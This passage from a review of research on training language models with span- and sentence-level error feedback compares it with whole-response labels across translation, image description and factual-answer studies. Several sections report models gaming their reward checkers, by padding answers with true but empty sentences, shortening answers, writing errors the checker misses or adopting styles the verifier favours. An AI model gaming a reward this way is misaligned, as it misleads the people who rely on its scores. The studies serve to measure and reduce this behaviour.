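Rewriting the whole answer appears to matter more than isolating single edits. Training on pairs of an original answer and its full rewrite gave a rating 147 points higher than training on plain preferences. The contrast in such pairs is clearer, since the rewrite should be better in several respects and worse in few. Restricting each pair to a single edit raised the rating only from 1612 to 1620 with the same number of pairs, so there is no sign that the model benefited from seeing exactly which passage had changed.

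But the model was given the marked passages and the reasons for each mark when it wrote the revisions, which might have been weaker without them. CH-Wang and colleagues did not include a model trained on rewrites made without human marks. Their experiment therefore shows the combined value of marks and rewriting, but not how much of that value a model could have achieved by revising its answers unaided.

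In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) tested location without rewriting. They fine-tuned translation models on about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations in which professional translators had marked errors. For each marked span, they minimized

$$-w \log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole span, given the text before it, and $w$ is the severity of the error. Suppose a model that has written "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" gives "in" a probability of 0.9 and "1913" a probability of 0.4. The span "in 1913" then has probability 0.36 and, with $w = 1$, a loss of 0.45. Lowering "1913" to 0.05 cuts the loss to 0.05 without changing "in". A mark with loose boundaries therefore does less damage than it would if training penalised every word separately.

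The researchers also reduced the same marks to labels for whole translations, which they used in three ways. The table shows results for training that included human reference translations, scored with MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality on which lower is better.

| Training | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by total error score | 3.56 | 4.06 |
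| Penalise every translation containing an error, imitate the rest | 3.16 | 3.99 |
| Imitate only references and error-free translations | 2.95 | 4.00 |
| Penalise marked spans, imitate the text before the first error | 2.88 | 3.97 |

Using the locations of errors clearly helped in English–German compared with penalising whole translations, but made little difference in Chinese–English. A second metric, COMET, showed the same pattern, which is reassuring because MetricX had been trained on some of the same annotations.

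As the fourth row shows, discarding every translation that contained an error achieved about 95% of the improvement from marks in both language pairs, so comparing marks only with weak uses of whole-response labels can be misleading. Discarding worked partly because the references supplied good examples for every source text. A project with only a model's own answers may have few flawless ones to imitate, especially if the answers are long.

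Much of the benefit in English–German came from ignoring unmarked text after the first error. In training without references, penalising the marked spans improved the score from 3.49 to 3.33 (lower is better), and ignoring the later text improved it further to 2.94. Zhang and colleagues argue that text after an error is a poor example because it continues a sentence the model should not have begun. If this holds for factual answers, annotators could mark the first error and stop, which would save work on answers with many errors. Nobody appears to have tested this, and ignoring the later text made no difference in Chinese–English. It may also discard good training data, such as a true sentence after a false date.

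Zhang and colleagues derived every label from the same marks, so they compared how useful the information in each kind of label was, not how much each kind would help on a fixed budget. A project that collected only whole-translation labels could have spent the savings on labelling more translations.

### Marks and corrections in image description

Image description is closer to the problem of factual errors than translation is, because a description can mention objects that aren't there. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) had ten annotators label segments of 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or analysis (subjective interpretation). They then trained the model InstructBLIP to make accurate segments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely, without paired or rewritten descriptions. On 50 new images, the share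 of descriptive words that people judged inaccurate fell from 29% to 17%.

That result shows that marks can reduce errors without rewriting, but Gunjal and colleagues did not compare them with whole-response labels. The result also depended on how training treated text that was neither true nor false. When they penalised such analysis along with errors, the inaccurate share was 30%, no better than before training. They suspect the penalty discouraged the model from ending with a general remark, so it kept describing and ran out of accurate things to say.

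Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked people to correct the errors instead. Annotators revised about 1,400 answers, changing an average of 2.65 segments in each, and the researchers trained a model called Muffin on pairs of original and corrected answers. They then tested whether giving the corrected segments five times the weight of other text would help. Human annotators checked each version of the model on 146 examples:

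| Training | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Original Muffin | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned on a standard set of questions about images | 65.1% |
| Also trained on corrections with standard DPO | 57.5% |
| Also trained on corrections with extra weight on changed segments | 55.5% |

The extra weight reduced the number of responses with hallucinations from 84 to 81, which could easily be chance. Errors about positions became rarer and errors about numbers more common. Standard DPO on corrected answers already uses location indirectly, because the original and corrected answers are identical up to the first correction, so that text has the same log-ratio in both and cancels out of the loss. The small difference between the last two rows therefore shows only that extra emphasis on location adds little to a correction.

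Yu and colleagues also report that 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as 2,200 preference labels from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Writing a correction may take longer than choosing between two answers, so the elevenfold difference doesn't measure how much human time was saved. The datasets also came from different projects, and the corrections had the advantage of being made to Muffin's own answers.

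Only a direct comparison of marking and correcting errors can show whether people need to do the rewriting. In translation, *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) found that the two produced comparable gains, by both automatic metrics and human evaluation, but marking took far less human effort. Together with the rewrites in CH-Wang and colleagues' project, this suggests that people should mark the errors and a model should do any rewriting. For factual errors, the model would need access to the evidence, or it might replace one false date with another.

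### When more detailed feedback made the reward model worse

Collecting other kinds of detailed feedback can waste the annotation budget. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to predict how satisfied people would be with computer-generated images, using about 5,000 images that were each rated by nine people. One reward model learned directly from the average rating. The others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and then combined these predictions into an overall rating.

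The direct model predicted people's ratings better even with the same number of images. Its advantage was larger for a fixed budget, because the researchers assumed that each attribute cost as much to label as an overall rating. That assumption was too pessimistic, as they later found when they timed people comparing pairs of images. An overall choice took 52.7 seconds, while most single attributes took between 13 and 24. All eight attributes of image quality together took 186 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as the overall choice rather than eight times. Lower labelling costs would reduce the direct model's advantage but not remove it, since it also predicted ratings better with equal numbers of images.

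Collins and colleagues suggest several reasons why the detailed model did worse. The attributes may not have been the ones people cared about. Their labels came from AI models, not people, and may have been wrong. The simple formula that combined the attributes may also have lost information. The disadvantage disappeared when each reward model selected images and people compared the selections. People chose the direct model's image 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure otherwise.

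A second experiment supports the first explanation. The researchers replaced human ratings with an artificial score based only on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on those three attributes now beat the direct model. Adding further attributes hardly helped, and training only on other attributes made the predictions much worse.

The experiment applies only partly to text, because each attribute described the whole image and none showed where a problem was. It is closest to asking annotators to rate an answer separately for clarity, tone and completeness. Marking factual errors should help reduce them if the marks are accurate, because the relevant attribute is known in advance, as in the second experiment. But factual marks cover only part of what makes people prefer an answer overall. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they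 removed one reward at a time. Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information.

### An equal-hours test on factual errors

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared factual errors after training on span marks and on whole-response labels that took the same number of annotator hours. Wu and colleagues' 2023 result therefore remains the main evidence from human feedback, although it comes from a small model that was given the relevant passages when answering questions.

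A new test would need to use the same prompts, starting model and preliminary fine-tuning for every kind of feedback, and to limit annotators by hours rather than by number of items. It should also include the control missing from the highlighting project, in which the model revises its answers without seeing any marks, and a version that only imitates the error-free answers. Annotators who don't know which model wrote an answer could count both its true and false statements, so that a model couldn't score well just by saying less.

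## Training experiments in which models supplied the feedback

When a model labels the errors, researchers can get labels for hundreds of thousands of responses and train on the same data with and without localized feedback. But they often measure the results with the same kind of model that labelled the errors, which can make the training look more effective than it is.

### Leaving misplaced sentences out of the loss

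Gu and colleagues tested localized feedback by changing only the loss. Their method, Mask-DPO, trains on pairs as DPO does, but counts only the true sentences of the better response and the false sentences of the worse one. With $a_i = 0$ for a true sentence and $a_i = 1$ for a false one, the two log-ratios become

$$M_w = \sum_{i:\,a_i=0} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{1}, \ldots, s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{1}, \ldots, s_{i-1})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j:\,a_j=1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{1}, \ldots, s_{j-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{1}, \ldots, s_{j-1})}$$

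where the first sum runs over the better response and the second over the worse one. The loss is then $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(\beta(M_w - M_l))]$. For the Curie pair, it includes the four true sentences of the better biography and the false ones about Kraków and 1944 in the worse one. The false Chemistry date and the true sentence about the Sorbonne drop out.

The mask stops the model from being trained to produce the sentence with the false date, but it doesn't train the model to avoid that sentence, even though the sentence is labelled false. The model still trains on the sentence about Curie's death, and learns to produce it as a continuation of text that includes the error. Zhang and colleagues found that ignoring text after an error helped in one of their two translation directions.

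The pairs came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions. ANAH-v2, a checker trained for this dataset, labelled every sentence for errors. Each question's answers with the highest and lowest shares of error-free sentences formed a pair. Gu and colleagues then trained on these pairs with and without the mask, and tested the resulting models on 177 questions about other topics.

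| Training | Error-free sentences, by ANAH-v2 | Supported claims, by FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The mask adds 9.1 points when measured with ANAH-v2 but only 2.1 with FActScore. One likely reason is that ANAH-v2 also chose the training pairs, so the model may have learned to write errors that ANAH-v2 doesn't detect. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. ANAH-v2 also counts a sentence with no facts as error-free. In the sample answer they publish, the trained model ends with a sentence saying it hopes the answer has helped the reader, which raises the ANAH-v2 score but contains no facts for FActScore to count.

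However, the gain from ordinary DPO is also smaller in the same proportion when measured with FActScore, falling from 19.3 points to 4.0. By either measure, the total improvement is about 50% larger with the mask. This would be expected if FActScore responds less to any change, for example because it rejects many true claims that its source doesn't mention. ANAH-v2's scores may still be inflated, since both versions of DPO trained on its labels and could have exploited it equally.

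On the test questions, Mask-DPO reduced unsupported claims per answer from 21.3 to 18.6, as measured by FActScore, while supported claims barely changed, from 6.0 before training to 5.9 after. On biographies, which the training data did not include, the score rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but supported claims fell from 16.8 to 12.2. Tian and colleagues' method, which trains on whole responses ranked by FActScore, reached 38.0% with 15.9 supported claims. Mask-DPO was therefore 1.4 points more precise on biographies but gave about a quarter fewer supported claims.

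### What the sentence labels were worth

Gu and colleagues already needed sentence labels to choose the pairs, so the mask added no labelling cost. Their comparison is good evidence that a developer who already has such labels should use them in the loss, but it doesn't show whether the labels are worth paying for. A test of that would give both methods the same budget, so that ordinary DPO could use cheaper response-level labels and train on more questions.

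A rough estimate is still possible, because Gu and colleagues also trained Mask-DPO on parts of the data:

| Questions | Topics | Questions per topic | Error-free sentences, by ANAH-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 894 | 3 | 65.0% |
| 2,682 | 2,682 | 1 | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 1,788 | 3 | 71.6% |
| 5,364 | 2,682 | 2 | 73.0% |
| 8,046 | 2,682 | 3 | 77.5% |

Ordinary DPO scored 68.4% with all 8,046 questions. Mask-DPO exceeded that score with a third of the questions when each came from a different topic, and would need about half with three questions per topic. A masked pair was therefore worth roughly two to three ordinary pairs, close to the break-even ratio of 2.3 in the statistical example with moderately correlated errors. This estimate relies only on the in-house checker. It may also overstate the value of response-level labels, because the ordinary DPO run used pairs selected with sentence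 labels.

Gu and colleagues did these runs to compare adding new topics with adding new questions on old topics, and new topics helped more. With 2,682 questions, covering three times as many topics added 4.0 points. With 5,364 questions, covering 50% more topics added 1.5 points. The choice of topics also mattered. Training on the half of the topics closest to the test topics in the model's representations gave a score of 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the other half. When the topics were split at random, the two halves gave almost the same score.

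Most of the sentence labels were unnecessary for the mask. ANAH-v2 labelled about 257,000 responses, but at most 16,092 were used in a pair. A developer could rank all the responses with an overall score that takes little compute, then label sentences only in the two selected for each question, which would cut the sentence labelling by 94%.

The source of the labels and responses mattered at least as much as the mask. Measured by ANAH-v2, training on pairs chosen with FActScore gave 56.8%, 11.6 points below ordinary DPO on pairs chosen with ANAH-v2. Measured by FActScore, the difference was only 0.8 points. Mask-DPO on answers from a different model reached 59.4%. When Llama was shown a reference document while writing the better answers, training on them left it at 39.4%, worse than with no training. SePO, which estimates a reward for each token, scored 58.5%, well below ordinary DPO. Gu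 and colleagues suspect that the model supplying those token rewards didn't suit the task. If so, the finer feedback did harm because it came from a poor source.

### One verdict against a score for each claim

Chen, Asai and colleagues got better results from Binary RAR, a cruder pass/fail reward, than from rewarding the share of claims that VeriScore labels as supported. The table gives their results for the model Qwen3-8B.

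| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Unsupported claims, WildHallucination | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Average of the two | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |

Binary RAR and VeriScore did equally well on WildHallucination, which covers a wide range of people, places and things, so Binary RAR's lead in factuality comes from the biographies. The two rewards differed much more in their effect on general quality. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the win rate fell by 1.4% of its starting value with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with VeriScore. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR had a wider lead in factuality (37.7% unsupported claims, against 46.9% with VeriScore), and the AlpacaEval loss from VeriScore was smaller,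 at 8%.

Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the difference to the partial credit that VeriScore gives. For example, a response with 20 claims, 4 of them false, scores 0.8. Adding 20 obvious truths raises the score to 0.9 without correcting any errors. A pass/fail verdict stays at 0 until every contradiction is removed. The researchers saw the VeriScore-trained model move towards vague, high-level statements, and they warn that it can also add true but irrelevant facts.

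General quality fell with each of three compromise rewards. One turned VeriScore into a pass or fail at 0.5, which still let responses with many errors pass. Another counted claims that the evidence did not contradict, and the model produced correct but less relevant statements. The third kept Binary RAR's single check but used a rating from 0 to 10, and the model learned which styles the verifier rated highly.

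Pass/fail feedback can also be exploited, because a very short answer contains few errors. The model gave such answers when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak. Biographies from the final version of Qwen3-8B were shorter, falling from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

A pass/fail reward also provides no training signal when every response to a prompt gets the same verdict, because GRPO only compares responses with one another. This experiment used eight responses per prompt. If each had a 5% chance of passing, all eight would fail 66% of the time. Binary RAR avoids some of these cases by passing any response that the stored pages don't contradict. A verifier that required support for every claim would fail far more responses.

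The experiment compares two ways of checking and scoring a response. It shows that claim-level checking can be worse than a single verdict when the results for each claim are only averaged. It does not test localization, because both rewards reach the model as one number per response.

### Whether claim-based scores have to backfire

An average over claims does less damage when the reward also measures quality. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of a VeriScore reward, and had a judge compare the answers with those of the original model:

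| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Adding a comparison with a reference answer lowered precision by 1.6 points but turned a loss of quality into a gain. Chen, Asai and colleagues do not mention such a term in the VeriScore reward they tested, so much of the AlpacaEval drop may come from leaving it out. They also stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit the damage, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000. More training might have narrowed the gap in factuality but widened the gap in quality.

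Li, Wang and colleagues found a different side effect when they used FActScore as the reward. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, precision rose slightly, but the model won only 29.6% of comparisons with its starting version. When they kept the same checking but also rewarded the number of claims, the win rate rose to 70.3% and precision fell only from 0.780 to 0.757.

In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* used both rewards as baselines on several models. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, so a model can't do well just by saying less. GPT-5 checked the claims. The table shows averages over five sets of questions, with results for the study's own method in the last column.

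| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Reliability labels on reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Neither reward is consistently better, and neither had much effect on the two smaller Qwen models. Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's biography score only from 39.90 to 40.05. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose model removed more than half its claims on biographies and kept nearly all the correct ones, which should have raised the combined score considerably. The newer figures make the ranking of the two rewards uncertain, but they don't refute the older ones, because the training prompts and the checker differed and baselines usually get less tuning than a study's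 own method.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also reproduced little of the gain reported for the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. In the rerun, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies, compared with 21.2 in the original, and by 2.8 points on a set of everyday factual questions, compared with 19.5. Answers also became less detailed. The rerun lasted 400 steps and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, so the model may have been trained too little. Still, a developer who adopts one of these rewards can't count on the published gain.

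The last column of the May 2026 table provides better evidence for localized feedback than the results for either reward. VeriScore checked the claims in each step of the model's reasoning, and the researchers marked each step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then removed from the answer any content based on unreliable steps. The model learned to imitate the reasoning, the labels and the filtered answer together.

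In a second version, the models trained without the reliability labels in their reasoning. The average was 69.7 instead of 73.1 for Qwen3-14B, and 67.8 instead of 71.8 for Llama. Labelling the unreliable steps therefore added 3 to 4 points beyond the gain from filtering the answers. Because VeriScore both supplied the labels and measured the outcome, some of that gain may not carry over to a different checker.

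### Marks that guide a rewrite

The highlighting project by CH-Wang and colleagues left open whether a model could have revised its answers equally well without the marks. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, using marks from a model instead of people. GPT-4 and GPT-4V labelled a small set of image descriptions and answers sentence by sentence, giving each hallucination a type and a severity from 1 to 3. The researchers trained a cheaper detector on these labels. The detector marked new responses, and LLaVA-1.5 rewrote them. Each rewrite and its original formed a preference pair.

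Their loss, called HSA-DPO, multiplies the log-ratio of the original by its average severity per sentence, $S$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y) - S\,h(\hat{y})]\big)$$

A five-sentence description has $S = 3/5 = 0.6$ if it contains one major error and $S = 0.2$ if it contains one minor error. Ordinary DPO corresponds to $S = 1$, so the method mainly weakens the penalty on responses whose errors are few or mild. The sentence labels guide the rewrite, but the loss uses only their average.

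| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Responses with a hallucination, Object HalBench | Responses with a hallucination, AMBER | Objects in the image that the response mentions, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewrites without marks | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Rewrites guided by marks, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Rewrites guided by marks, HSA-DPO | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

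Rewriting without marks hardly helped, so most of the gain came from the marks. However, the rewriter was a weak model from the same family as the model being trained, and without marks it probably missed many of the errors it tended to make itself. A stronger rewriter might need the marks less. Weighting by severity added little, as did putting extra weight on the corrected segments in Yu and colleagues' work.

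Training with marks also worked much better than training with coarse feedback. The feedback may have differed in source as well as detail, because GPT-4V gave the coarse feedback and the trained detector gave the marks. Part of the improvement came from caution, since the models trained with marks mentioned about 6 percentage points fewer of the objects in the AMBER images than the model trained on coarse feedback.

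Xiao and colleagues put the cost of 16,000 preference pairs at $600 with their detector, $1,600 with GPT-4V and $4,800 with human annotators, or about 4, 10 and 30 cents per pair. The detector took 5 seconds per item, GPT-4V took 8 and people took at least 20. Training the models took another 5.7 hours, so the detector is faster overall than GPT-4V only after about 6,800 items. These figures compare sources of feedback but don't include a price for the coarse labels, so the cost of the extra detail remains unknown.

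### Putting the reward where the error is

Several methods from 2026 use the locations of errors in reinforcement learning. One is BALTO, in which Li, Guo and colleagues penalise only the words that make a claim false and neither penalise nor reward the rest of the claim. If a penalised word also belongs to a true claim, the penalty takes precedence.

This precision makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful. When the reward is the average over a response's 20 claims, one wrong verdict shifts it by 0.05. With token-level rewards, the same mistake puts the full penalty on the words of a true statement. Xie and colleagues therefore weight each verdict in training by its estimated reliability. They also mix in mathematics problems to preserve the model's general reasoning ability.

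*Think Through Uncertainty* falls between the two approaches. Its model outputs a confidence for every claim, and the total reward for the response applies only to the words of the claims, not to the confidence statements. Training the model to make true claims therefore can't distort the calibration it learned earlier. But a false claim still gets the same reward as the true claims in the same response.

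*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) rewards individual reasoning steps without using outside evidence. GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, and the method rewards a step when the other responses agree with it, giving more weight to responses with a better final result. It targets cases in which the model has learned a fact but gets it wrong in context. If seven responses date Curie's Chemistry prize to 1911 and an eighth says 1913, the step giving 1913 gets a lower reward. But if the model has learned the wrong date and all eight responses say 1913, the method rewards the error.

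Localized rewards don't remove the incentive to pad. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a verifier checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against the supplied text, and the reward goes to that sentence's tokens. The model learned to produce correct sentences that added no information, the same weakness that Chen, Asai and colleagues had blamed on averaging over claims. The researchers added a penalty for repetition. They count a sentence as redundant if the verifier approves it and it is similar enough to an earlier one, and they penalise the model when several sentences return to the same point.
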